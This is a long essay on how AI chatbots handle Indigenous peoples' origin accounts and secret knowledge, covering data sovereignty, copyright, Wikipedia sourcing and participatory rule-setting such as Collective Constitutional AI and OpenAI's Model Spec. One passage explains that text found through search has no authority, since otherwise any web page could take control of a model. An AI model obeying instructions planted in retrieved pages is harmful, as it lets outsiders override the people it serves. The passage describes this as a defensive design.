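- Attributed accounts side by side: "The people's council writes that they have always lived at the river mouth. Geneticists have concluded from ancient and modern DNA that most of their ancestors came from the north about 4,000 years ago. The DNA is good evidence of that movement, but it cannot show when the ancestors began to see themselves as this people."
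- Community account first: "They have always lived at the river mouth, as their council explains on its website. Researchers have also studied their genetic history, and I can summarise that work if you like."
- Referral: "The council's website gives the people's own account of their origins. The regional museum has a guide to the genetic research."
- Refusal: "I can't answer questions about this people's origins."

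| Answer | Accuracy | Attribution | Restricted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended summary | Contradicts itself | None | Discloses the cedar root |
| Side by side | Reports both accounts and the strength of the DNA evidence | Names the source of each claim | Safe if it uses only what the council has published |
| Community account first | Right about what the people hold, but omits the migration | Clear for the council, vague for the researchers | Safe on the same condition |
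| Referral | Nothing false, but no answer either | Names both sources | Safe if the linked pages are |
| Refusal | Nothing to assess | None | Discloses nothing, but the user may find the 1911 book |

The blended summary is the worst of the five, though it may read the most smoothly. A chatbot could resolve the summary's contradiction by explaining that the ancestors arrived from the north and became a people at the river mouth. That may be true, and some members might accept it. But others may mean that their ancestors were literally always there, and a chatbot should not attribute to them a compromise they never made.

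The side-by-side answer is the best one for this question. It tells a user who asked where the people came from what the evidence indicates, what the people themselves say, and whom to ask about each. Some members of the community will still dislike it because it puts their account next to a laboratory's and then comments on the evidence. Their complaint is reasonable if the chatbot never examines other peoples' origin stories this way. But without that comment, a user might think the DNA evidence is much weaker than it is.

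If a teacher asks what the people believe about their origins, the community's account should come first and may be all she needs. If someone asks what happens at an initiation, a referral is better. Refusing makes sense mainly when a user asks for the secret part, and even then the chatbot can explain that the people don't share it and offer the public part.

All of this assumes that the developer knows which part is secret. The collector may have printed the passage about the cedar root on the same page as a recipe for smoked fish, without marking either as secret. A model instructed to respect secrets could still repeat the passage, and the council might have to tell the developer which passage is secret to get it blocked.

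## Can control over data and sources give a community control over the account?

A collector printed the secret part of the imaginary coastal people's origin story in 1911, and a developer can train a model on his book without asking anyone. Once a chatbot repeats the passage, the people's council can only complain. Many Indigenous organisations therefore want to act earlier, by governing the recordings, documents and web pages that models learn from. Such control gives a community power over material that outsiders can't get elsewhere, such as hours of recorded speech in a rare language, but much less power over accounts of its history, because outsiders have already published so many.

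### What the UN Declaration promises

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Four of its articles bear on who describes a people's culture and past:

- Article 11 gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain, protect and develop their culture in its past, present and future forms, including historical sites, artefacts and literature. States must offer redress for cultural or spiritual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent.
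- Article 13 gives them the right to use, develop and pass on their histories, languages and oral traditions, and to keep their own names for communities, places and people.
- Article 15 gives them the right to the dignity and diversity of their cultures and histories, "which shall be appropriately reflected in education and public information".
- Article 31 gives them the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their heritage and traditional knowledge, and their intellectual property in both.

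Article 13 protects a people's right to tell its own history but leaves everyone else free to tell it too, so it supports a voice in the account. Article 15 applies to what others publish, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a portrayal is appropriate. The word "control" in Article 31 suggests a right to decide, though only over the people's own heritage and knowledge. The family with the secret song could cite Article 31 against a chatbot that discloses the words, but the council could hardly use it to challenge a geneticist's estimate of when its ancestors arrived.

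The Declaration is a resolution addressed to states, so none of these articles binds an AI developer directly. *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026), a white paper on Wikipedia and its sister projects, reports that 144 states voted for it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four have since endorsed it. Canada has passed a law to implement it, but Australia has not.

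Companies could adopt the Declaration voluntarily, but even the Wikimedia Foundation, the free-knowledge organisation that runs Wikipedia, leaves it out of its human rights policy, which cites several other UN agreements (*Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and Indigenous Data Sovereignty Guide*, 2026).

### Copyright and the elder's story

When a community wants to keep a story out of a model, copyright often protects the wrong person. In the guide, Janke and colleagues imagine an Aboriginal elder telling a sacred story that the community has passed on for generations. A linguist writes it down and so becomes the copyright holder. More than 70 years after the linguist's death, the text is in the public domain and anyone may copy it, even if that harms the community.

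Copyright is a poor fit for the elder's story, which is much older than the linguist's notes, has no single author, and carries obligations that never expire. Copyright begins when someone writes down or records words, belongs to an identifiable author, and eventually ends. It also protects wording rather than content, so a chatbot that retells the plot in new sentences may not infringe even the linguist's rights.

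Australians use the term Indigenous cultural and intellectual property for a people's rights in all of its heritage, including stories, languages, ecological knowledge and the records outsiders have made. Janke developed the idea in a 1998 report. Australian law still does not recognise it as a right, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026), which cites IP Australia, the agency that administers patents and trade marks.

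The government has promised a separate law, in stages. CAMD's *OFTA Consultation update*, a notice from an association of museum directors, said that a bill on fake art, merchandise and souvenirs was expected in 2025, and that officials would begin consulting that year on broader protection. The broader protection matters more here, because a ban on fake souvenirs would do little about a chatbot's version of a creation story. In the white paper, Janke and colleagues expect a law within the next few years. Janke chairs the expert group advising on the law, which makes her well informed but may also make her optimistic.

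IP Australia is more cautious. In a submission on national cultural policy, it calls the law "complex and long-term" and proposes smaller measures in the meantime. It also cites a study that estimated the net benefit of a new right at just over A$1 billion over 20 years. That economic case depends mainly on businesses earning money from traditional knowledge, which does not help a family that wants to keep its song secret and make no money from it.

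One of the smaller measures is a community-managed database where outsiders could identify traditional knowledge and contact its owners. A developer could use it to learn whom to ask about the 1911 book. The council would have to describe the secret passage well enough for the developer to recognise it, without revealing the secret to others who consult the database.

Australia has also refused to create a copyright exception that would let AI developers mine protected works without permission. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee on AI went further and found that creators must keep control of their work. *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, by the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS, welcomed that finding. This should help a living Aboriginal painter whose pictures a developer wants to use. But when a linguist writes down an elder's story, copyright law treats the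 linguist as the creator of the written version.

### Data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, storage, interpretation and use of data about them. Canadian First Nations express it in the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, if a university surveys a community's health, the community owns the results collectively, controls who uses them, can consult them wherever they are held, and ideally keeps the files itself. Possession probably matters most in practice, because a community with the files on its own server doesn't have to rely on the university's promises.

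The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international group of Indigenous leaders and researchers, wrote the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, which scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A free, well-indexed collection of recorded folk tales could meet all the FAIR principles even if the people who told the tales had no say in it and gained nothing from it.

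OCAP and CARE are not laws. A researcher who needs a community's cooperation can sign a contract agreeing to follow them, but a developer who copies a public website usually has no such contract.

The claim also becomes harder to defend as the definition of data widens. Janke and colleagues define Indigenous data as "any data, facts, information or statistics about Indigenous people", as well as data that comes from them or is about their culture or Country. This definition would include the Washington Post's count of deaths at American boarding schools. If a right to own and control data covered everything in the definition, the newspaper would have needed permission to publish its count, and a tribal government could stop reporters from revealing how it spent its money.

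A community's claim to control is much stronger for things its members supplied themselves, such as recordings, survey answers or DNA, since outsiders would not have them without the members' trust. Control over interpretation still needs a limit. A community that lends its recordings to a linguist can fairly ask to comment on his or her conclusions before publication, but letting it block those conclusions would raise the same problem as a tribal veto over the Ancient One's DNA results.

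### Licences, labels and locked archives

Te Hiku Media, a charity collectively owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is one of the best-known examples of data sovereignty in AI. It began in 1990 and has long worked to revive the Māori language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's archive holds around 1,000 hours of recordings of Māori speakers, that it builds its models only from material people contributed with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership. One resulting system transcribes Māori speech with 92 per cent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 per cent accuracy, according to Telkom University's *Maori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026).

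Te Hiku Media releases its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, which prohibits using them for discrimination or surveillance. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku's article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* connects it with data sovereignty and Māori self-determination. The terms for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription service, also forbid using the service to build Māori datasets or language models, and they leave guardianship of uploaded recordings with the uploader. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Te Hiku's partnerships with outside agencies also operate under the Kaitiakitanga licence.

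Te Hiku can refuse a request for its archive without going to court, because it holds the files. Enforcing the licence once someone has access would be harder. If a company used Kaituhi to transcribe 500 hours of Māori radio and trained its own model on the transcripts, the model might show no obvious sign of where they came from. Even if Te Hiku found out, it might have to sue in a foreign court, before a judge unfamiliar with the licence's central idea.

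Outsiders may also find enough speech elsewhere to train a model. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including some in Māori. Te Hiku's licence can't cover recordings that someone else put online. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku's guide to its work on the subject, links to an evaluation whose title describes Whisper as "another case study in Colonisation".

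Old recordings often belong to broadcasters, who set the terms of access. In September 2024, RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, issued a release listing conditions for access to its recordings, which apparently applied to Te Hiku (RNZ, 2024). Nobody was to make money from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties had agreed. RNZ also wanted a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names no longer in use. These conditions are sensible, but they show that whoever holds the recordings initially controls their use.

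Some researchers would rather hand a model over to a community than license it. Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist, helped build one that reads Māori text aloud. Telkom University reports that he has not released it publicly and is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians instead of his university. A company has donated web hosting and computing power for a year. After that, someone will have to pay for them, and a community that can't afford the servers may need an outsider to keep its own model running.

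Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, provides labels that communities can attach to digital material to explain who may use it, how to credit it and what restrictions custom imposes. A community might use a label to ask that only women listen to a recording, but the label doesn't prevent men from playing it. A program collecting text for an AI company may also copy the transcript without the label. Labels therefore let a community state its wishes in the catalogue, but not decide how the material is used unless the archive agrees to enforce them.

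Local Contexts grew out of Mukurtu, an archive that the Warumungu community in Australia's Northern Territory developed with Anderson and Christen in 2007. Mukurtu is now free software that other communities use to manage access to their own material. FirstVoices, in British Columbia, is a similar platform for languages, where each community decides whether an item is public or only for authorised members. In South Dakota, the Native BioData Consortium stores research data on a reservation, and researchers must get permission from the community whose data they want.

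The First Languages AI Reality project, which the engineer Michael Running Wolf leads at the Mila institute in Montreal, aims to build speech recognition for North American Indigenous languages with very few recordings. A community can refuse to take part by not supplying any. If its language has a hundred speakers and no radio station, that refusal may be enough to stop the work on that language.

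| Tool | What a community can refuse | What makes the refusal work |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's licence | Access to the archive, and forbidden uses of its tools | Keeping the files beforehand, or detecting a breach and suing afterwards |
| Local Contexts labels | Nothing outright, but it can state its wishes | Goodwill, or an archive that enforces the label |
| Mukurtu and FirstVoices | Public access to an item | Access controls, and members who don't pass on copies |
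| Native BioData Consortium | A researcher's request for its data | Possession of the data |
| First Languages AI Reality | Recordings of its speakers | Outsiders having no other recordings |

### Changing what models read

Communities can also try to improve public sources. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026) notes that many language models learn partly from Wikipedia and its sister projects, so a mistake there can reach people who never read Wikipedia. In July 2026 the organisation, which supports those projects in Australia, released the white paper and the guide by Terri Janke's law firm.

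The guide describes an imaginary Wikipedia page about an Aboriginal community. The page relies on the work of an anthropologist from the 1930s, whom the community has criticised for spreading misinformation. The community's own booklets contain corrections by elders, but Wikipedia prefers scholarly books and major news organisations to self-published booklets and oral history. The page therefore keeps the anthropologist's account and omits the corrections, and a model trained on the page learns his version.

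In their guide, Janke and colleagues propose that editors prioritize "CultureStrong" sources, which Indigenous people created or led, with informed consent and respect for custom. An editor would ask, "Who has the cultural authority to tell this story?" The guide also sorts material by risk, from general information to secret or sacred knowledge. It draws on True Tracks, Janke's ten principles for working with Indigenous culture, which include consent, attribution, secrecy and a share of any benefits.

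The proposal would fix the imaginary page, because the elders' corrections are good evidence about their own community. But cultural authority doesn't guarantee accuracy. An official history from the Cherokee Nation in 2007 might have passed the test and still misrepresented the Freedmen. Editors could use community publications to establish what a community says about itself, and weigh them against other evidence on what happened. They would then have to scrutinize the anthropologist's account as closely as the elders', which they apparently haven't done.

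The guide applies to the board, staff and funded projects of Wikimedia Australia, but volunteer editors are free to ignore it. The white paper reports an "overwhelmingly positive response" to the guide at a conference of Australian editors in Canberra in April 2026. The authors were describing the response to their own draft, and editors who travel to a conference and discuss Indigenous rights are probably more sympathetic than those who stay at home.

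An earlier dispute suggests that others will resist. In 2023 Queensland officially renamed Fraser Island K'gari, its Aboriginal name. *Wikipedia war of words waged over First Nations names* (Wong, 2025) reports that editors fought for a year over whether the article should keep the European name. Elsewhere, people tried to remove Indigenous names altogether. According to UTS (2025), Heather Ford, a researcher who studied these disputes, said that only 6 per cent of Australian places had an associated First Nations name. Article 13 of the UN Declaration protects a people's own place names, but an editor who prefers "Fraser Island" can cite Wikipedia's rule on using the common name.

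*I really like Wikipedia, but I don't trust it* (Carlson and Rana, 2024) reports the views of 34 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Wikipedia users. Participants found the site useful but worried about mistakes and about non-Indigenous editors writing about their cultures without oversight.

Some experienced editors think reform doesn't go far enough. Stuart Yeates, a non-Māori New Zealander who once championed the Māori-language Wikipedia, concluded in a 2026 essay that it was a Western project with little Māori support, and that Māori must lead any replacement. Janke and colleagues describe a Māori contributor who wrote about the nineteenth-century chief Tara Te Irirangi and found knowledge so precious that she felt it wasn't hers to share. She asked why leaving it out should make her article less worthy. A good encyclopaedia article can leave out such knowledge, though readers should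 know if the omission affects a disputed fact.

At the University of British Columbia, librarians and other contributors asked living Indigenous authors for permission before writing about them on Wikipedia, and let those who wished review the draft. This comes close to giving the subjects a right to decide what is written about them. Such a right does little harm when the subject is a poet whom nobody has written about, but if everyone could veto their own biography, politicians could keep criticism out of theirs.

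In October 2026 Wikimedia Australia's *ICIP and IDSov* announced a second phase, including a list of evaluated CultureStrong sources, case studies and online training. The list may be the most useful part, because an editor in a hurry is more likely to check a list than read a guide.

### What withholding costs

Creative Commons writes the open licences Wikipedia uses. Its *25 Years of Partnership* (2026) recounts how a staff member described a dilemma for museums and archives at Wikimedia's 2026 conference in Paris. Institutions that open their collections risk having AI companies' programs scrape them relentlessly, while those that close them disappear from the view of the people they serve. An Indigenous community faces the same dilemma, and others may also describe it without its participation.

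Suppose a developer has collected 200 documents about the coastal people, 180 by outsiders and 20 by the council. The council objects to AI companies using its work for free and blocks access to its 20. The developer still has the other 180, including the 1911 book. Its model will still answer questions about the coastal people, but without any of the council's corrections.

Te Hiku's position is different because its recordings are hard to replace, so a developer who wants good Māori speech recognition has a reason to negotiate. If the developer instead wants a paragraph about where the coastal people came from, a museum's page will do, and most users won't notice. Refusing access therefore gives a community bargaining power only when outsiders have no acceptable substitute for its material.

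The council may still have good reasons to refuse. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) argues that AI systems consume shared knowledge on a huge scale without returning the value that sustains it. A small community that spends years recording its elders has a particularly strong complaint if a company profits from the recordings. The loss to the public may also be modest, because 20 of 180 documents might not have changed the model's answers much.

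The council would probably do better to treat training and search separately. Some AI companies use one program to collect pages for training and another to find pages when a user asks a question, so the council could ask them to keep its history page out of training but still let chatbots look it up and credit it. This depends on companies respecting the request and on the chatbot's search finding the page.

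Communities can also add their own accounts to the public record. Members of the Atikamekw Nation in Canada have translated more than 1,000 articles, recordings and captions for Wikimedia projects into their language, in an effort that began in a secondary school classroom. But this takes people and time. Scholars and Mapuche students in Chile began a Wikipedia in the Mapuche language in 2011 and wrote over 500 entries, yet it is still in the trial area where new language editions start. Wikimedia Chile decided that software alone was not enough and began working with Mapuche teachers and journalists.

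None of these methods can withdraw material that has already been released. An author who releases a work under a Creative Commons licence can't later withdraw permission from people who have copied it. If Wikipedia's editors deleted the secret passage today, it would remain in other websites' copies, in developers' stored training text and in models that people have already downloaded. Copyright also doesn't give anyone ownership of facts, such as the date of a battle or the meaning of a ceremony.

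Removing some copies is still worth doing. A sentence in a scanned book from 1911 may reach a few dozen readers a year, while a popular chatbot could repeat it to thousands. The council might persuade a large company to leave the book out of its next model's training data, even if it can't persuade every library to remove its copy. The family can protect an unpublished song much better by keeping it off computers altogether, since even an archive with labels and passwords holds a copy that someone could leak.

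## Can communities set the rules and tests for a model's answers?

Once a developer has copied the collector's 1911 book, the coastal people's council cannot stop a model from learning the secret passage. But the developer still makes choices that affect what the model does with it. Staff write rules for answers, raters compare sample answers, a search program picks documents, testers look for faults before release, and someone reads complaints afterwards. A community could take part at any of these points. Companies have asked the public for help with some of them, but in the best-documented projects researchers or company staff made the final decisions.

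### Letting the public write the rules

Some developers have a model choose the better answers during training, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution. A principle such as "Do not retell stories that a people keeps secret" could change the model's answers about every people, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried letting the American public write the list of rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 adults who took part proposed 1,127 statements about how it should behave and cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers removed duplicates, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

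Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers had chosen that cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

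*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose the score to prevent that, since strong opposition from either group gives a statement a low score. But the score protects only the groups that the software identifies. Suppose 1,000 people vote, the software divides them into groups of 700 and 300, and the 300 include ten members of one small people. If those ten reject a statement that everyone else supports, its score is 1 × 290/300, or about 0.97, and it passes easily. If the software had treated the ten as a separate group, the score would have been zero.

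A sample of this size would rarely include even one of them. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so the study had one participant for every 260,000. For a people with 10,000 adult members, only about one such sample in 26 would include a member.

The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's list, and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. Positive reframing might suit an argument about taxes, but it would be a bad way to answer a question about children who died at boarding schools.

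Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far models with constitutions follow a specific principle. A community that had won a rule about secret stories would want to know whether the model followed it. Developers can test this if they choose to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) announced a set of scenarios for checking whether the company's models follow its rules.

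Researchers at Google DeepMind held small group discussions instead of a mass vote. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. In 90-minute online sessions, participants discussed whether a chatbot's replies were appropriate. Two of the researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what people had said.

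Ten of the 38 rules asked for impartiality. The researchers found one such rule among those DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow, and none among the developers' rules for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Participants also wanted sources for factual statements and less certainty about complicated subjects. One person in a Latino group objected that chatbots dwell on the bad side of some cultures, and imagined one introducing the United States by its gun violence and "a regressive human rights stance". This suggests checking any description of a people by seeing whether the model describes powerful countries in the same way.

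None of the four groups was an Indigenous people, and "Southeast Asian" covers many peoples. The researchers also chose the subject, insulting and harmful speech, so participants had little reason to suggest rules about origin stories or secret songs.

### Where a community stands in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to give less mainstream traditions proper cultural context and to represent the groups that hold them with respect. One sample question is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and mentions human rights criticism of some rulings. OpenAI rejects an answer that adds that modern courts should probably replace it.

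OpenAI wants models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. How much attention a small people's view gets then depends heavily on whose acceptance counts. Most of the coastal people may accept that their ancestors always lived at the river mouth, while hardly anyone elsewhere has heard the claim.

OpenAI also tells models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive, since a refusal can favour the status quo. Its example is the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, discussion of which the Chinese government censors. Under the same guideline, a model should answer a user who asks about slavery in the Cherokee Nation, whatever the Nation's leaders prefer. But the guideline could also lead a model to tell a sacred story that a council wants left out. OpenAI asks models to comply with role-play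 requests without imposing an objective point of view, so a user who wants text in the voice of an Aboriginal elder will probably get it unless another rule applies.

These rules give communities no right to make decisions. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Text that a model finds through a search has no authority unless one of them grants it. If the council writes "Please do not retell the story of the cedar root" on its website, a model should treat this as information about the council's wishes, which it need not obey. OpenAI has a good reason for this restriction, because otherwise anyone with a web page could take control of the model.

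The council could gain some authority by becoming a developer. If it built its own app on OpenAI's model, it could instruct the model not to tell the story there, and a user's request would not override that instruction. The ban would not affect people who asked ChatGPT directly.

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the rules, and a group of staff from several departments approves them. In October 2026 the company reorganised the rules around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It also added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could help models respect mourning customs about naming the dead, if the relevant norms include those of the people an answer describes and not just the user's.

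In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He contrasted OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model of good character might respect a mourning custom that no rule mentions. But if it didn't, the family would find it harder to complain, because they could not point to a broken rule.

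### Ratings

Communities could also influence a model by rating its answers during training, but raters can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how much this limit matters. Meta, where most of them worked, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday question, participants picked the best of four answers, some more religious or traditional and others more secular or individualistic.

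People within every country disagreed a great deal. The researchers put the same questions to 21 models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and individualistic, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to one question, at least one reflected traditional values only about 15 per cent of the time. A grieving believer who wanted religious comfort would usually have had no suitable answer to choose, however many questions she rated.

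The researchers raised the figure for traditional values to 60 per cent by asking a model to write four answers together that represented "diverse values". The models had evidently learned about these values but seldom expressed them by default. This remedy may fail for a small people, because a model that was never trained on the council's account can't produce it for raters and may invent one instead.

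Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a public collection of 233,319 comparisons, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of the five countries. This is much better than asking whoever is available, but it can still leave a small people with almost no influence. Suppose that 1,000 raters compare two answers about the coastal people, and one answer includes the cedar root. The five raters who belong to the people all reject that answer. The other 995 know nothing about the secret, and 600 of them prefer the answer that includes it because it is a better story, so the developer would train the model to tell that story.

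A developer could avoid this by sending such questions only to members of the people concerned, but it would first have to find them and decide who counts as a member.

### Approved sources

A council may find it easier to choose the documents a model searches than to influence its training. The developer would limit the model's searches to a collection the council has approved and tell the model to answer only from what it finds there. If the council removes a document, the model can stop using it the same day.

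A project in Hawaii works with supplied documents in a similar way. The Kaiapuni programme runs the world's only large-scale system of school tests in Hawaiian, and *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes a community-based process for developing these tests with the help of language models. The process is meant to have Hawaiian-language experts and testing specialists work together on the same questions. The project suits this approach because the task is narrow and the programme already exists to serve Hawaiian speakers.

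A general chatbot would be harder to restrict to the approved collection. A user may ask about the coastal people in the middle of a conversation about salmon, so the developer would need a way to detect when to switch to the collection. The model could also add something it had learned in training from the 1911 book. If the council left the geneticists' findings out of the collection, a teacher should know that she was reading the council's own account, or she might assume the chatbot drew on all the available sources.

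### Tests before release

A developer could ask communities to check a model's answers before releasing it. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried a version of this at Google with AI-generated pictures. In India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, 37 people wrote requests for pictures of their own cultures, judged the results alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately did not define a good representation. From the discussions they identified five things that people look for:

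- Incorrectness: whether a particular object is wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- Missingness: whether something expected is absent. One participant noticed that no picture of Sri Lanka, an island, showed a beach.
- Specificity: whether details belong to the right group, such as a Marathi sari rather than one from elsewhere in India.
- Coherence: whether the details belong together. One picture showed people boating at a Sikh temple, where nobody does that.
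- Connotation: what a picture suggests. In one set of pictures of Pakistan everyone had a beard, which participants connected with Western stereotypes.

An outsider with a photograph could check the tower but would probably overlook the boats. Sometimes even participants could not explain what was wrong, and said only that a picture had a certain "vibe". A fixed questionnaire would not capture that kind of judgement.

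The workshops also showed how much members of a community disagree. Some Pakistani participants wanted more modern clothes in the pictures, while others thought that traditional dress represented most women better. One wanted the pictures to show stray cats and electricity poles, and said that others did too but that ambassadors would want the country "whitewashed". Participants' knowledge of customs also varied. One from Skardu, in the mountains, described ten days of celebrations and egg contests for the holiday of Nauroz. Another had never heard of anyone marking it in Lahore or Karachi, so a developer that asked only people in the big cities would have missed these customs.

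Qadri and colleagues admit that such workshops take time and fit badly with the industry's preference for methods that work everywhere. They studied pictures, so workshops on written history might need a different design. They also left it to future research to work out how the results should change a model.

Other researchers have started to build tests of text that developers can rerun. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and subject experts helped collect the data and judge the answers for a test of health chatbots. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, researchers drew on Igbo cultural sources and had native speakers check the material. They found that most models lacked cultural knowledge even when questioned in English, and that switching to Igbo mainly made the models' language worse. Training on more Igbo text might therefore improve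 the grammar without supplying the missing cultural knowledge. The researchers also found that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding, and they consider human judges the best standard.

No community in these projects could stop a release. Giving every community that power over the whole model would be unworkable. If 100 councils each had an independent 95 per cent chance of approving a given model, all of them would approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. A narrower power is more realistic. The developer could still release a model that failed the coastal council's test, but until it passed, the model would refer questions about the coastal people to the council's website and the regional museum.

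### Corrections after release

Because a chatbot's answers vary, some errors will appear only after release. OpenAI collects public feedback through forms and other means, and writes that this has led to many changes in its rules. This lets people suggest changes, but it is a weak remedy for a community with an urgent complaint, such as a leaked secret, that can't wait for the next revision.

A better process would give a recognised council a named contact, a deadline and a reason for any refusal. The developer might block a web page from the chatbot's search within hours, add an instruction or a filter within days, and remove the passage from the training text for the next model. After each step, it should test many wordings of the request, because a model that no longer produces the story when asked directly may still produce it when a user requests a bedtime tale about a cedar tree.

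The developer should not have to accept every complaint. It should remove a secret or correct a false statement about the council's own beliefs, but it could keep the geneticists' findings even if the council disliked them.

### When participation is cosmetic

In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make its project look legitimate. Abeba Birhane and colleagues discussed the limits of participation in *Power to the People?* (2022), and three of Birhane's co-authors later worked on STELA. In the STELA paper, Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participation can be "extractive" when a developer uses a community's knowledge to improve a technology that mainly benefits the developer.

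| Project | What participants did | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Proposed principles and voted on them | Which statements to remove, how to score them and where to set the cut-off |
| STELA | Discussed sample conversations | The subject, the samples and the wording of the rules |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | Picked the best of four answers | The questions and the answers on offer |
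| Thick evaluations | Requested pictures and judged them | How to group the judgements, and whether to act on them |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Sent feedback | Every change to the rules |

The American voters changed how a trained model behaved, and STELA's participants raised concerns that developers had largely overlooked, so "cosmetic" is too harsh a word for all of this work. Researchers also had sensible reasons for some of their decisions. For example, Huang and colleagues removed a proposal that the chatbot should report illegal activity because the model had no way to report anything.

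But no participant could insist on a result that the company disliked. The Goddess visitors at Çatalhöyük had been in much the same position. A company could give a community more authority by making a limited promise in advance, such as agreeing to block any passage that a recognised council identifies as secret. The council would then have the right to decide whether that passage is blocked.

### Thousands of peoples and one model

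A developer has thousands of peoples to consider for one general model, but the cost of paying participants is a poor excuse for not consulting them. STELA paid each person $150 and averaged 11 people per group. At that rate, paying participants from 5,000 peoples would cost about $8.3 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. Moderators, translators and experts would cost much more, and some communities would want to be paid for years of advice rather than an afternoon.

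Conflicting claims are a more serious obstacle. A developer seeking approval for an answer about the land dive on Pentecost would get different instructions from Telkon Watas, the local tourism association and perhaps a national council. The developer has no good way to choose among them, and an answer that satisfied one might offend the others. It can still attribute each claim to whoever makes it. For secrets, it could honour any credible request to withhold material at first and review the difficult cases later, because wrongly omitting a verse for a month does much less harm than wrongly publishing it.

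A developer could also begin with communities that have asked for help, or where tests show its model does worst, rather than with every people at once.

### A model of one's own

A community that doesn't want to negotiate with a large company could run its own model. The community would choose the documents, write the rules, decide who may use the model, and shut it down if it caused problems. None of the projects above gave a community these decision rights over a general chatbot.

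A small people would struggle to train such a model from scratch, because learning to write fluently takes far more than a few hundred documents. It would probably start from a general model that anyone can download. That model might already have learned from the 1911 book, and further training would make the secret passage less likely to appear but would not guarantee that it was gone. The community would also need money for servers and people to maintain them. For a narrow job such as transcribing recordings or searching an archive, a small system may be cheaper and better.

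The community's model would also reach far fewer people. A teacher in a distant city will probably ask the chatbot she already uses, and the council has no say over what that chatbot writes.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed way to combine the two. The design, called Modular Pluralism, connects a general model to a collection of small community models. Developers can add another community model without retraining the general one. When the teacher asks about the coastal people, the general model could query that community's model and use its reply.

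This design would deal with much of the problem of scale, but it doesn't settle who is in charge. A researcher could build a small model to represent a culture without asking anyone who belongs to it. The general model might also rewrite the community model's reply and put back the cedar root that the council took out. The council would control its account only if it ran the small model and the developer agreed to show the reply unchanged, under the council's name. The developer could still put the geneticists' findings beside the reply.
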